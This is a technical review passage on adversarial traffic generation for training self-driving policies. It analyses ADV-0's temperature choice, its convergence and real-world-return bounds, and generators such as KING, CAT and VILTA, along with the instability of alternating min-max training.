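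These numbers can't be interpreted without the units of $\hat J$. The estimate follows the ego's driving reward without the speed bonus, so each metre of progress adds one point. Nie and colleagues describe no rescaling before the selection step. Without rescaling, a candidate that reduces the ego's progress by one metre more than another is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to be selected at τ = 0.1. This supposedly moderate setting would then almost always select the worst candidate for the ego, with meaningful randomness only among candidates with nearly equal estimates.

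The result at τ = 5.0 is even harder to reconcile with raw returns. A candidate that lowers the ego's return by 50 points would be 22,000 times as likely as a harmless one, so the traffic would be far from random. Both descriptions would make sense if the code first rescaled the returns in each list to run from 0 to 1. At τ = 5, the worst candidate for the ego would then be only 1.2 times as likely as the best, and at τ = 0.1, a candidate halfway between them would keep a small chance. Readers cannot check this because the code is not public. Anyone who reuses the value 0.1 should test it on their own reward scale.

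Two details of the method also make the adversary harsher than τ alone would. Preference learning uses its own temperature of 0.05, and the method then selects from the generator's output again at 0.1. If the generator learned its target perfectly, these two steps would apply the exponential factor twice, with the same effect as a single temperature of 0.033.

The selection formula also leaves out the candidates' prior probabilities. This is correct if the candidates are independent random draws, because likely paths then appear more often. But the generator removes near-duplicates, so a common manoeuvre may appear only once, like a rare one. In the three-path example at τ = 10, leaving out the prior probabilities would raise the share of cut-ins from 56 to 98 per cent.

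The poor results near zero fit an observation from robotics. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found that a pure worst-case adversary kept a simulated walking robot in collapsed postures from which it learned little. They instead penalise the adversary for attacking when the robot is already close to falling. Weakening attacks in such states produced higher and less variable returns than ignoring the robot's state or attacking harder. A KL penalty depends on how unusual the hostile path is, not on how much danger the ego is already in, so the adversary can still use an ordinary-looking path to make an endangered ego crash.

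### The convergence theorem

ADV-0's convergence theorem concerns a Bellman equation that contains the soft minimum. For a guess $V$ at the value of each state, one update is

$$(\mathcal{T}V)(s)=\max_a\left[-\tau\log\sum_Y p(Y)\exp\!\left(-\frac{R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a,Y]}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

These updates converge to a single solution because the update is a contraction, like the robust Bellman equation. If two guesses differ by at most Δ in every state, the terms $R+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V]$ differ by at most γΔ. Adding a constant to every return raises the soft minimum by exactly that constant, and adding it to only some returns raises the soft minimum by less, so the two soft minimums also differ by at most γΔ. Taking the best action does not widen the gap, so the updated guesses differ by at most γΔ.

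This part of the theorem is sound, but ADV-0 alternates between training two neural networks instead of performing these updates. To connect the two procedures, Nie and colleagues assume that each player solves its problem exactly, and they cite a theorem from Tessler, Efroni and Mannor's *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019).

That theorem covers a game in which an adversary takes over the agent's controls with a fixed probability at each step. In every round, the algorithm finds the agent's best policy against the current adversary and then moves the adversary towards a better response. Tessler and colleagues prove that the value converges to that of the Nash equilibrium. But they attribute the simplicity of the adversary's update to the game's special structure, which is missing from their second game, where the adversary adds a disturbance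 to each action. Hostile traffic does not take over the ego vehicle's controls either, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

The two-car game shows what can go wrong even when both players respond perfectly. Take τ = 5 and a prior with 1 per cent cut-ins, and let the players respond in turn:

- The ego keeps its speed, and the adversary's best response is to cut in 80 per cent of the time.
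- The ego now does better by braking, because cut-ins exceed the break-even rate of 25 per cent.
- Against a braking ego, cutting in gains the adversary nothing, and its rate falls to 0.7 per cent.
- The ego goes back to keeping its speed, and the cycle starts again.

If neither player sees the other's action first, the penalised game has an equilibrium in which the ego keeps its speed in 61 per cent of encounters and the other car cuts in 25 per cent of the time. The players never reach this equilibrium if each keeps switching completely to its best response to the other.

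Small steps work better in principle. The gradient of the soft minimum with respect to the ego's parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta\left(-\tau\log\sum_Y p(Y)\,e^{-J_\theta(Y)/\tau}\right)=\sum_Y q^*(Y)\,\nabla_\theta J_\theta(Y)$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary policy gradient in traffic that the optimal adversary controls. The ego therefore performs gradient ascent on the soft minimum if it takes one small step, waits for the adversary to find its new optimum and then steps again. In the two-car game, this procedure leads to the 61 per cent equilibrium. With neural networks, it may stop at a local optimum. ADV-0 is closer to this procedure than to complete best responses, but its adversary trains only after every five ego updates and never reaches the exact optimum. Experiments are therefore needed to show how stable such training is in practice.

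### Where the implementation departs from the proof

The theorem includes the KL penalty in the value of every state, so the ego receives extra reward for reaching states where the adversary has to behave improbably. In training, the ego receives only its driving reward. Nie and colleagues call this difference intentional.

The omission does no harm when the adversary chooses one path per episode, because the penalty then depends on the scene and the adversary's probabilities, and the ego's driving cannot change either while the adversary is fixed. The gradient formula above needs no penalty term for the same reason. The omission would matter for the adversary in the theorem, which makes a new choice in every state after seeing the ego's action.

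Nie and colleagues also concede that 32 candidates cannot represent all possible paths, and that their estimates of the ego's return may be biased. They argue that the estimates only need to rank the candidates correctly. This is reasonable for the preference labels, which record only which of two paths is worse for the ego, but not for the selection step, where the size of each difference determines the probabilities. An estimator that doubled every difference would still rank the paths correctly, but it would halve the effective temperature.

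The paper presents the theory as identifying what to optimise and why, and the algorithm as a tractable way to do it. On that reading, the convergence result describes an idealised game and does not guarantee that a particular training run ends at an equilibrium.

### The bound on real-world return

ADV-0's other main theorem is meant to carry robustness over to real roads. Write $\mathcal{P}_{\text{real}}$ for real traffic, $\mathcal{G}_\psi$ for the trained generator and $\mathcal{G}_{\text{ref}}$ for the frozen prior. The theorem states

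$$J(\pi,\mathcal{P}_{\text{real}})\;\ge\;J(\pi,\mathcal{P}_\psi)-\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{G}_\psi\,\|\,\mathcal{G}_{\text{ref}})\big]}$$

where $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. The proof compares the two kinds of traffic one step at a time. At each step, the expected value of the next state can differ by at most $2V_{\max}$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. Pinsker's inequality caps this distance at $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, and adding up the discounted steps gives the penalty.

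The experiments supply numbers for this formula. The discount factor is 0.99, and Nie and colleagues report a "KL drift" of 0.27 after two million training steps. The penalty is then

$$\frac{\sqrt2\times0.99}{0.01^2}\times\sqrt{0.27}\;R_{\max}\approx 7{,}300\,R_{\max}$$

Every return lies between $-100\,R_{\max}$ and $100\,R_{\max}$. The theorem guarantees only that the real return is above about $-7{,}200\,R_{\max}$, which is true of every policy, including one that crashes immediately. The bound could rule out a possible return only if the divergence were below 0.0002, which is more than a thousand times smaller than the reported drift. The bound is still uninformative over just the 90 steps of a nine-second scene, because the penalty is about $1{,}650\,R_{\max}$ and the largest possible return is $60\,R_{\max}$.

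A better proof of the same kind would not help much. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that standard bounds of this type overstate how errors build up and become vacuous at high discount factors. They derive the tightest possible version. For rewards between 0 and 1 and equal reward functions, it is

$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d)}$$

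where $d$ is the total variation distance at each step. A divergence of 0.27 allows $d$ to be as large as 0.37, and the bound is then about 97 out of a possible 100. If 37 per cent of the probability can shift at every step, only 1 per cent of the original distribution is sure to remain after ten steps, which is one second of driving.

The main weakness is the assumption that the traffic shifts anew at every step. ADV-0's hostile car receives one path per episode, so the shift happens once. The average of any quantity can then change by at most its range times the total variation distance:

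$$|J(\pi,\mathcal{P}_\psi)-J(\pi,\mathcal{P}_{\text{ref}})|\;\le\;(J_{\max}-J_{\min})\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{\text{ref}}$ is traffic drawn from the prior. If returns range over 60 points, a divergence of 0.27 allows a gap of 22 points. This is still a weak guarantee, but it does exclude some outcomes.

Even this calculation depends on what the drift of 0.27 measures, which Nie and colleagues do not define. They also report a drift of 0.11 for CAT, even though CAT never updates its generator and its divergence in the theorem would therefore be zero. The ego trains against paths selected from the generator's list, which shifts the traffic further. Always taking the worst of 32 independent draws produces a divergence of about 2.5 by itself.

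### The safety certificate

A companion theorem replaces the return with an expected safety cost $J_C$. If the ego's cost under attack is at most δ, then

$$J_C(\pi,\mathcal{P}_{\text{real}})\;\le\;\delta+\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{G}_\psi\,\|\,\mathcal{G}_{\text{ref}})\big]}$$

Here δ is a cost limit, not the KL limit from earlier. In ADV-0 the cost of a step is 1 if the ego crashes or leaves the road and 0 otherwise, so $C_{\max}=1$. The added term is again about 7,300, but the discounted cost cannot exceed 100 even if every step is a violation. Nie and colleagues call the theorem a worst-case safety certificate, but with their own numbers the bound does not rule out any possible level of cost.

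The condition on δ also needs checking. Two of the six learning algorithms train the ego with explicit cost limits, of 0.4 and 0.3. Against ADV-0's attacks in held-out scenes, the egos' average costs were 0.67 and 0.54, respectively. A certificate for these egos would have to use the measured costs, because the training limits did not hold in new scenes.

### Real traffic and the prior

The proof contains a further assumption that does not appear in the formula. To replace real traffic with a quantity they can compute, Nie and colleagues assume that the prior closely approximates it. Yet they also present the theorem as covering any real traffic within a certain KL divergence of the prior, including the long tail. These are different claims. If real traffic differs from the prior, the distance between them has to appear in the penalty as well:

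$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{G}_\psi\,\|\,\mathcal{G}_{\text{ref}})\big]}+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{G}_{\text{real}}\,\|\,\mathcal{G}_{\text{ref}})\big]}$$

where $\mathcal{G}_{\text{real}}$ is the distribution of paths in real traffic. The second divergence is the one that matters for rare dangers, and changing the adversary cannot reduce it.

The bound also doesn't show why adversarial training should help. Its penalty falls to zero, its minimum, when the adversary is identical to the prior. If real traffic matches the prior, as the proof assumes, the best way to raise the real return is to train in the prior's traffic without an adversary.

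The soft minimum itself provides a more useful guarantee. Because $q^*$ minimises the return plus the penalty, no other distribution of paths can score lower. For any traffic distribution $r$, therefore,

$$\sum_Y r(Y)\,J(Y)\;\ge\;-\tau\log\sum_Y p(Y)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}\;-\;\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p)$$

The guarantee holds for all traffic at once and weakens gradually as the traffic moves away from the prior. Raising the soft minimum strengthens the guarantee for all traffic, which is a reason to train against the penalised adversary.

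In the three-path example at τ = 10, a district might have 10 per cent of drivers cutting in, 8 per cent drifting and 82 per cent holding their lane. The divergence from the prior is 0.14, so the ego, whose soft minimum is 40.3, is guaranteed to average at least 40.3 − 10 × 0.14 = 38.9. It actually averages 44.2. A more careful ego that earns 45 on every path has a soft minimum of 45. It does better than the first ego in this district but worse in ordinary traffic, where the first ego averages 48.6.

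This guarantee has conditions too. It requires the true soft minimum, which ADV-0 can only estimate, and it applies only to drivers who commit to a path as ADV-0's hostile car does. The prior must also give dangerous behaviour some probability, although that probability need not be accurate. Suppose the ego's return is 0 when another driver runs a red light and 50 otherwise. If the prior probability of this is one in a million and the true rate at some junction is one in a thousand, the ego is still guaranteed to average at least 49.9 at τ = 10. If the prior probability is zero, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee disappears, even for a junction where only one driver in a million runs the light.

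Nie and colleagues' theorems have a similar limit, because they assume that real traffic stays within the range of the prior. They call this a strong assumption but consider it necessary for any simulation built from recorded data. They say the guarantees cover rare but plausible events that the pretrained generator can represent, but not anomalies outside its domain.

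## How the adversarial traffic is generated and updated

The Gibbs formula describes an ideal penalised adversary, but training requires actual paths for the hostile car. The generator must produce new paths thousands of times, because an attack that works against the current ego may fail after more training. Generators differ mainly in how they search for a path and in what information about the ego they require.

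### Gradient descent through a vehicle model

Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, start from a harmless scene in the CARLA simulator and adjust the traffic until the ego crashes. The adjustable quantities are the steering and acceleration commands of each hostile car, which come to 160 numbers per car in a 20-second scene with 80 steps. Their method, KING, simulates the scene with the ego driving, computes a cost, shifts all the commands slightly in the direction that lowers it, and simulates again. The cost is

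$$\mathcal{C}=\phi_{\text{ego}}+\lambda\,\phi_{\text{adv}}+\gamma\,\phi_{\text{road}}$$

The first term is the average distance between the ego and the closest hostile car. The second grows when hostile cars come too close to each other, and the third grows when one of them leaves the road. The constants λ and γ set their weights.

KING finds the update direction by differentiating the cost through a kinematic bicycle model, which makes every position a smooth function of earlier commands. For example, an extra 1 m/s² of acceleration for one quarter-second step puts the car 2.5 metres further along ten seconds later. The gradient gives the effect of every command at once, whereas a black-box search has to find these effects by trial and error.

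A hostile car's commands also affect the cost through the ego's reaction. KING leaves this effect out of the gradient, although the ego does react in the next simulation. This saves time and allows KING to be used with non-differentiable simulators. Hanselmann and colleagues tested 80 routes with one, two or four hostile cars, and allowed three minutes of computing per route. KING caused a crash in 82.5 per cent of cases, compared with 68.3 per cent for the best black-box search. Using the full gradient reduced KING's rate to 75.8 per cent, because each iteration took 1.7 times as long. The researchers suspect that the ego's reaction will matter more once the ego is harder to attack.

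KING has no traffic prior, so it keeps traffic realistic only by requiring adversarial cars to stay on the road and avoid each other. A rule-based driver with perfect information about the scene could not handle about 20 per cent of the attacks.

The attacks also depend on exactly how the ego drives. Hanselmann and colleagues held out a set of solvable scenes in which the original ego always crashed. After further training on ordinary traffic alone, it crashed in only 57 per cent of them. The hostile paths stay fixed once KING has found them, so a small change in driving style can be enough to avoid the crash. Training that included other attacks lowered the rate to 29 per cent, so 60 per cent of the improvement required no attacks. Training with attacks also helped more generally, reducing crashes in hand-written junction scenes from 17 to 8 per cent, while ordinary traffic alone brought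 no improvement there.

### An adversary that learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can also train the hostile driver. The adversary observes the scene, chooses an action at every step and receives reward when the ego does badly. If $G_t$ is the ego's return from step $t$ onwards, the gradient of the ego's return with respect to the adversary's parameters is

$$\nabla_\psi J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\psi\log\mu_\psi(b_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

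The adversary moves its parameters in the opposite direction. The formula doesn't use the simulator's derivative, so the method works with any simulator. The method also produces a driver that can react to the ego, whereas KING produces one path for one scene.

The adversary is hard to train at first. It mostly drives off the road or misses the ego vehicle, so few of its samples contain useful information. Then, as the ego vehicle learns, the attacks that work against it keep changing.

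Designers often simplify the adversary's task. L2C, an early system, learned only where to place a cyclist and when to send it into the ego vehicle's path. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *CAT* that this falls far short of modelling how vehicles interact in real scenes. In GOOSE, a 2024 method, the adversary shifts the control points of a smooth curve that the hostile car follows.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that a standard reinforcement-learning adversary, trained from scratch to produce whole paths in recorded traffic, failed to converge in preliminary experiments. The paper gives no figures for this. FREA's adversary, however, did learn through reinforcement learning at CARLA junctions.

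### Choosing from a traffic model's proposals

CAT avoids the problem of starting from scratch by using a model that already knows how people drive. Its traffic prior is DenseTNT, a network that predicts where a vehicle may go. From the map and the first second of traffic, DenseTNT proposes 32 paths for the next eight seconds, each with a probability $P_i$. CAT compares each path with the ego's five latest drives in the same scene and picks the path with the highest score:

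$$\text{score}_i=P_i\sum_{j=1}^{5}w_j\,c_{ij}$$

The weight $w_j$ is the probability that the ego's policy gave to the actions in drive $j$. The term $c_{ij}$ is $0.99^k$ if the hostile path and the stored drive first collide at step $k$, and 0 if they do not collide. Later collisions count less because predictions further ahead are less certain. A collision after one second counts 0.90, and one after eight seconds counts 0.45.

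The score comes from Bayes' rule. Given a crash, the probability of a pair of paths is proportional to the product of three probabilities: that of the hostile path, that of the ego's path in response, and that of the two colliding. CAT approximates the second probability with stored drives, so its estimate does not account for the ego's response to the new path.

Suppose all five drives have equal weight and every collision happens at the same step. A path with probability 0.20 that causes a collision in one drive then scores twice as high as a path with probability 0.02 that causes a collision in all five. CAT thus ranks common manoeuvres that sometimes cause a collision above rare ones that nearly always do. $P_i$ is the probability of the path's destination, so CAT does not lower the score of an unusual route to a common destination.

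In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, CAT caused crashes in 86 per cent of scenes with a rule-based ego vehicle and 69 per cent with a trained one. STRIVE, an earlier generator that searches inside a learned traffic model, achieved 82 and 66 per cent. The difference in speed was larger. CAT took 3.3 seconds per scene and STRIVE took 153, so 10,000 training episodes would take about nine hours with CAT and almost 18 days with STRIVE.

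CAT never changes its traffic model. As the ego improves, the manoeuvres that still defeat it may become so unlikely under that model that none of the 32 proposals includes one. If no proposal collides with any of the ego's stored trajectories, every proposal scores zero and the choice among them is arbitrary.

ADV-0 compared several generators on Waymo scenes. Each generator received one of the ego's drives in recorded traffic, then set a fixed path for one hostile car. The table shows how often the ego crashed.

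| Traffic | Ego replays its recording | Rule-based ego | Trained ego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | – | 19% | 17% |
| GOOSE | 20% | 24% | 14% |
| KING | 23% | 24% | 21% |
| CAT | 90% | 43% | 37% |
| Hand-written attack | 100% | 75% | 70% |

GOOSE caused fewer crashes of the trained ego than ordinary recorded traffic did. KING did far worse than in its original tests, even against the replaying ego, which could not react. One possible reason is that the original tests began with hostile cars whose routes passed close to the ego. CAT nearly matched its published attack rate of 91 per cent against the replaying ego, but its rates against the two egos that could react were well below the published ones. Attack rates can therefore be compared only within one experiment.

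The hand-written attack, which simply bends a car's path into the ego vehicle's, caused the most crashes. Crash rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a generator, because a useful one has to find failures while keeping the driving realistic.

### Diffusion and vision-language models

A diffusion model generates samples by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, use one that generates the paths of all vehicles in a scene together, and they push the process towards a crash. If $u_t$ is the push at time $t$ and $g(t)$ the strength of the noise, the KL divergence of the steered traffic from normal traffic is

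$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T\frac12\left\lVert\frac{u_t}{g(t)}\right\rVert^2dt\right]$$

The size of the push therefore gives the divergence directly, without the probability of any single path.

The method first chooses a few vehicles to steer, because steering all of them would take a lot of computation and make the background traffic less realistic. It simulates the scene without an attack and estimates the time to collision for each pair of vehicles, assuming both keep their speed and course. Vehicles that often belong to high-risk groups become candidates. A small language model then rejects candidates that are parked, off the road or on a route that does not conflict with the ego vehicle's.

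The remaining vehicles can form a chain, in which a distant car disturbs a nearer one and only the nearer one threatens the ego. CAT cannot plan such a chain because it has a single attacker. To keep the plan intact, Guo and colleagues blend a rough version of the planned paths into the sample partway through denoising. The ego then trains on the finished scenes, and the next round of attacks targets the updated ego.

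They report 9 per cent more collision failures than the strongest baseline on nuScenes, and up to 21 per cent more on nuPlan. But the method may overlook some suitable attackers. A car travelling beside the ego at the same speed is well placed to cut in, but the method may not choose it because its time to collision is not finite.

*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general vision-language model, to generate adversarial traffic. The method selects the nearest car within a set distance of the ego vehicle and assigns it a manoeuvre from a fixed table. For instance, a car ahead in the same lane brakes suddenly, and a car in the next lane cuts in. The method uses a simple rule to draft an ordinary path from the car's current motion and the lane's waypoints, and Gemini edits the draft to make it more dangerous. Paths that Gemini generated from scratch were not challenging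 enough. The edited path may be impossible to drive, so the method smooths it and has a controller follow it under a model of the car's motion.

The researchers trained egos in one CARLA town and tested them in three, using three random seeds. In challenging traffic, the VILTA-trained ego crashed in 34 per cent of runs, compared with 57 per cent for a CAT-trained ego. The test appears to select the dangerous car by VILTA's own rule, which would favour the VILTA-trained ego. In normal traffic, the VILTA-trained ego crashed in 21 per cent of runs and the CAT-trained ego in 29 per cent, but the VILTA-trained ego had three times as many collisions per kilometre.

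VILTA prompts Gemini with the current scene but not the ego's past failures, and training never updates Gemini, so the attacks do not adapt to the ego's weaknesses. VILTA also assigns no probability to an edited path, so it cannot apply a KL penalty.

### How ADV-0 scores candidates without simulation

ADV-0 starts with the same DenseTNT model as CAT and also draws 32 candidate paths. Unlike CAT, it scores the paths by the ego's estimated return and then retrains the model.

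The most accurate way to score a candidate is to simulate the ego against it. At MetaDrive's top speed of 300 frames a second, 32 nine-second drives take about ten seconds. A training run of a million steps contains at least 11,000 episodes, so doing this every episode on a single simulator would add about 30 hours to a run that currently takes 5.9 hours.

ADV-0 instead compares each candidate with the ego's five latest drives in the same scene. At every tenth of a second, it checks whether the rectangles that represent the two cars overlap. It scores each drive by the ego's driving reward, without the speed bonus, up to the point where the ego collides, reaches its destination or leaves the road. The estimate $\hat J$ is the average score over the five drives.

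Suppose a candidate hits the ego 20 metres into four of the five stored drives, but misses it in the fifth, where the ego drove more slowly and completed the 50-metre route. The first four drives score 20 − 10 = 10 each after the collision penalty, and the fifth scores 50 + 10 = 60 with the arrival bonus, so the candidate averages 20. A candidate that never hits the ego averages 60.

ADV-0 keeps a separate list of drives for each scene because every scene has its own map. The ego first drives each new scene once in recorded traffic. The latest drives in a list can be old. With 400 training scenes and full-length episodes, the ego visits each scene about 28 times in a million steps, so five drives can span almost a fifth of training.

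### The bias from drives that cannot react

The score can overstate or miss danger because a stored drive records only how the ego responded to earlier traffic. If the hostile car blocks the road, the stored ego drives straight into it, so the score overstates the danger if the real ego would brake in time. The score can also miss danger when a car swerves towards the ego and turns back without touching it, because the stored ego continues undisturbed while the real one might swerve off the road.

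Because of the second error, all candidates that never collide with the ego in the five stored drives receive the same score, however differently they would affect a real ego. The ego's progress, its arrival and any departure from the road all come from the stored drive, so a candidate can change the score only by colliding with the ego, which ends the count.

ADV-0's return estimate is therefore still a prediction of collisions, weighted by how much progress each one would prevent. Yet in the comparison of adversary rewards, its selected attacks caused more non-collision failures than attacks chosen for collisions alone. Given this formula, those failures must come from the ego's reaction to a path that would have hit it on one of its earlier drives.

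The researchers measured the bias by using the 12,800 simulated drives from that comparison to check how well each scorer ranked the 32 candidates in a scene by the ego's true return. The pairwise accuracy in the table covers only pairs whose true returns differ by more than five points.

| Scorer | Rank correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Finds the worst candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 0.56 | 0.69 | 35% |
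| Most similar past drive | 0.64 | 0.73 | 44% |
| Trained reward network | 0.71 | 0.76 | 51% |
| ADV-0's geometric scorer | 0.77 | 0.80 | 61% |

The attacks that ADV-0's scorer selected lowered the ego's return from 43.2 to 29.9. The true worst candidates lowered it to 27.6, so the selected attacks achieved 85 per cent of that drop. The scorer still ranked one in five pairs of clearly different candidates in the wrong order.

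These errors seem to matter little for the ego's training. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also reports that egos trained with the true simulated returns crashed in 23.7 per cent of test episodes, compared with 24.0 per cent for those trained with the geometric scorer. The rate was 27.0 per cent when the scorer counted collisions but not progress.

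### Learning from pairs of paths

ADV-0 also uses the scores to update the generator. It pairs candidates from the same scene and labels the one with the lower estimated return as preferred, written $Y_w$, and the other as $Y_l$. It keeps a pair only if the estimates differ by more than five points, because smaller differences may be scorer errors, and the paths are more than two metres apart, to exclude near-copies.

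The number of pairs per scene is set to eight, and about four pass the filters. Without the return margin, almost all pass, but the trained ego crashed in 25.5 per cent of test episodes, compared with 24.0 per cent with the margin. A margin of eight left 2.5 pairs per scene and gave a crash rate of 24.4 per cent.

The update should move the generator towards the Gibbs distribution $q^*$, which contains the normalising constant $Z$. Computing $Z$ would require the ego's return against every possible path. Comparing two paths removes the need for it. Taking the logarithm of the Gibbs formula and rearranging gives

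$$-J(Y)=\tau\log\frac{q^*(Y)}{p(Y)}+\tau\log Z$$

The constant $Z$ depends on the scene but not on the path. When we subtract this equation for $Y_l$ from the one for $Y_w$, the last term cancels:

$$J(Y_l)-J(Y_w)=\tau\log\frac{q^*(Y_w)}{p(Y_w)}-\tau\log\frac{q^*(Y_l)}{p(Y_l)}$$

The earlier three-path example confirms this. At τ = 10, the adversary raises the probability of a cut-in from 0.01 to 0.565, so the first term on the right is 40.3. It lowers the probability of holding the lane from 0.90 to 0.342, so the second term is −9.7. The difference is 50, which equals the gap between the ego's two returns.

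ADV-0 combines this equation with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons. In that model, the probability of preferring $Y_w$ is $\sigma(J(Y_l)-J(Y_w))$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Replacing $q^*$ with the trainable generator $\mathcal{G}_\psi$, and $p$ with the frozen prior $\mathcal{G}_{\text{ref}}$, gives the loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{\mathcal{G}_\psi(Y_w)}{\mathcal{G}_{\text{ref}}(Y_w)}-\log\frac{\mathcal{G}_\psi(Y_l)}{\mathcal{G}_{\text{ref}}(Y_l)}\right]\right)$$

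The paper describes the loss as a negative log-likelihood but prints it without the required minus sign. Minimising the negative log-likelihood makes the more harmful path more likely relative to the other. The derivation comes from direct preference optimisation, which trains language models on people's choices between two answers. Here the preferences come from the scorer rather than people, and the scorer updates them as the ego changes.

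The paper proves that minimising this loss is equivalent to fitting the Gibbs distribution. The proof requires labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, under which a path that is worse for the ego by one point is preferred only 73 per cent of the time. ADV-0 instead always prefers the path with the lower estimate, so the loss keeps falling as the generator widens the gap between the two paths, even past the gap in the Gibbs distribution.

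In practice the generator probably stops far short of its target. The return margin of five suggests that the pairs use unscaled returns. At the training temperature of 0.05, a five-point difference would then require the generator to multiply the odds of the more harmful path by $e^{100}$. The reported KL drift of 0.27 is far too small for such a change. The learning rate and the number of updates therefore seem to matter more than the temperature in determining how hostile the traffic becomes.

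### What updating the generator adds

Updating made the attacks more dangerous and more unusual. The share of scenes with a critically short time to collision rose from 54 to 69 per cent, and the share from rare clusters (groups of unusual paths) rose from 14 to 25 per cent. Neither figure measures whether the ego vehicle could have avoided a crash.

Most of the adversary's strength comes from how it selects paths. When the frozen generator chose paths by their prior probability, the trained ego vehicle crashed in 12 per cent of scenes. Choosing the path with the lowest estimated return, with the generator still frozen, raised this to 36 per cent, and also updating the generator raised it to 41 per cent. Updating increased the time for a million training steps from 4.5 to 5.9 hours.

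A further experiment tested whether the pairs need to be updated as the ego learns. The researchers trained egos under five conditions with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous controls.

| Training traffic | Crashes | Route completed | Ego's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, no adversary | 34.4% | 67.2% | 42.7 |
| Frozen generator, selection by return | 31.4% | 69.0% | 44.4 |
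| Generator trained on pairs fixed in advance | 37.8% | 71.8% | 43.1 |
| Adversarial imitation with current preferences | 29.1% | 70.7% | 45.5 |
| ADV-0 with current pairs | 25.5% | 74.3% | 48.6 |

In the third condition, the researchers built the pairs once, using the ego as it was before training. They trained the generator the same amount as in ADV-0 and then froze it. The resulting ego crashed more often than one trained without an adversary, although it drove further and earned a slightly higher return. A plausible reason for the extra crashes is that the generator had learned to exploit early mistakes that the ego soon stopped making.

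The fourth condition instead trained the generator by policy gradient, with a second network scoring how closely the generated paths resembled recorded ones. It also used the current ego's returns, and the ego trained this way crashed less often than the one trained with fixed pairs. Current information about the ego therefore seems to matter at least as much as the pairwise loss.

The table gives only averages over five random seeds. In related TD3 experiments, crash rates varied by two to six points between seeds, so the gap between fixed pairs and no adversary could be chance. The 12-point gap between fixed and current pairs is harder to explain by chance. Updating helped most with TD3, lowering the crash rate by 5.9 points here, compared with an average of 1.8 points across six learning algorithms.

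## Training the two players in turn, and why it becomes unstable

The better results with current preference pairs suggest that the adversary has to keep learning as the ego improves. The standard way to arrange this is to let the players take turns:

```
start with an ego policy θ and an adversary ψ
repeat:
    hold θ fixed
        run episodes and change ψ to lower the ego's return
    hold ψ fixed
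        run episodes and change θ to raise the ego's return
```

The scheme comes from the robust adversarial reinforcement learning of Pinto and colleagues (2017), who trained small simulated robots, including an inverted pendulum, a hopper and a walker. These robots coped better than conventionally trained ones with changes to their mass or to the friction of the ground, and often did better even without disturbance. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the tasks involved no traffic, but the training loop has barely changed.

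In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the adversary trains after every five ego updates, making five passes with batches of 32 scenes. When the ego trains with PPO, a common learning algorithm, it updates every 4,096 steps. It therefore drives 20,480 steps between the adversary's turns, which gives the adversary about 48 turns in a run of a million steps.

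ADV-0's convergence theorem assumes that each player solves its problem exactly, which never happens in this loop. In practice, the players can cycle through strategies without converging, the adversary can become too strong for the ego to learn from, the ego can overfit to one opponent, and old data can mislead the ego after the adversary has changed.

### Why the players circle

The simplest example of circling is the game $f(x,y)=xy$. The ego chooses $x$ to raise $f$, and the adversary chooses $y$ to lower it. The equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. If both players move at the same time along their gradients with step size η, then

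$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\eta\,y_k,\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k-\eta\,x_k$$

The table starts at (1, 0) with η = 0.5. In the right-hand columns, the players take turns, so the adversary responds to the ego's new position.

| Step | Simultaneous | Distance from equilibrium | In turn | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 1.12 | (1, −0.5) | 1.12 |
| 2 | (0.75, −1) | 1.25 | (0.75, −0.88) | 1.15 |
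| 3 | (0.25, −1.38) | 1.40 | (0.31, −1.03) | 1.08 |
| 4 | (−0.44, −1.5) | 1.56 | (−0.20, −0.93) | 0.95 |

Simultaneous updates spiral outwards. Adding the squares of the two update equations gives

$$x_{k+1}^2+y_{k+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_k^2+y_k^2)$$

so the distance grows at every step, whatever the step size. Smaller steps only delay the problem. With η = 0.1, the distance is still about 145 times as large after 1,000 steps.

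Taking turns prevents the growth but doesn't bring the players to the equilibrium. They move around it in an ellipse, about once every 12 steps.

The two-car game has the same structure. If the ego keeps its speed with probability $p$ and the other car cuts in with probability $q$, the ego's expected return is

$$2.5-32\left(p-\tfrac1{16}\right)\left(q-\tfrac14\right)$$

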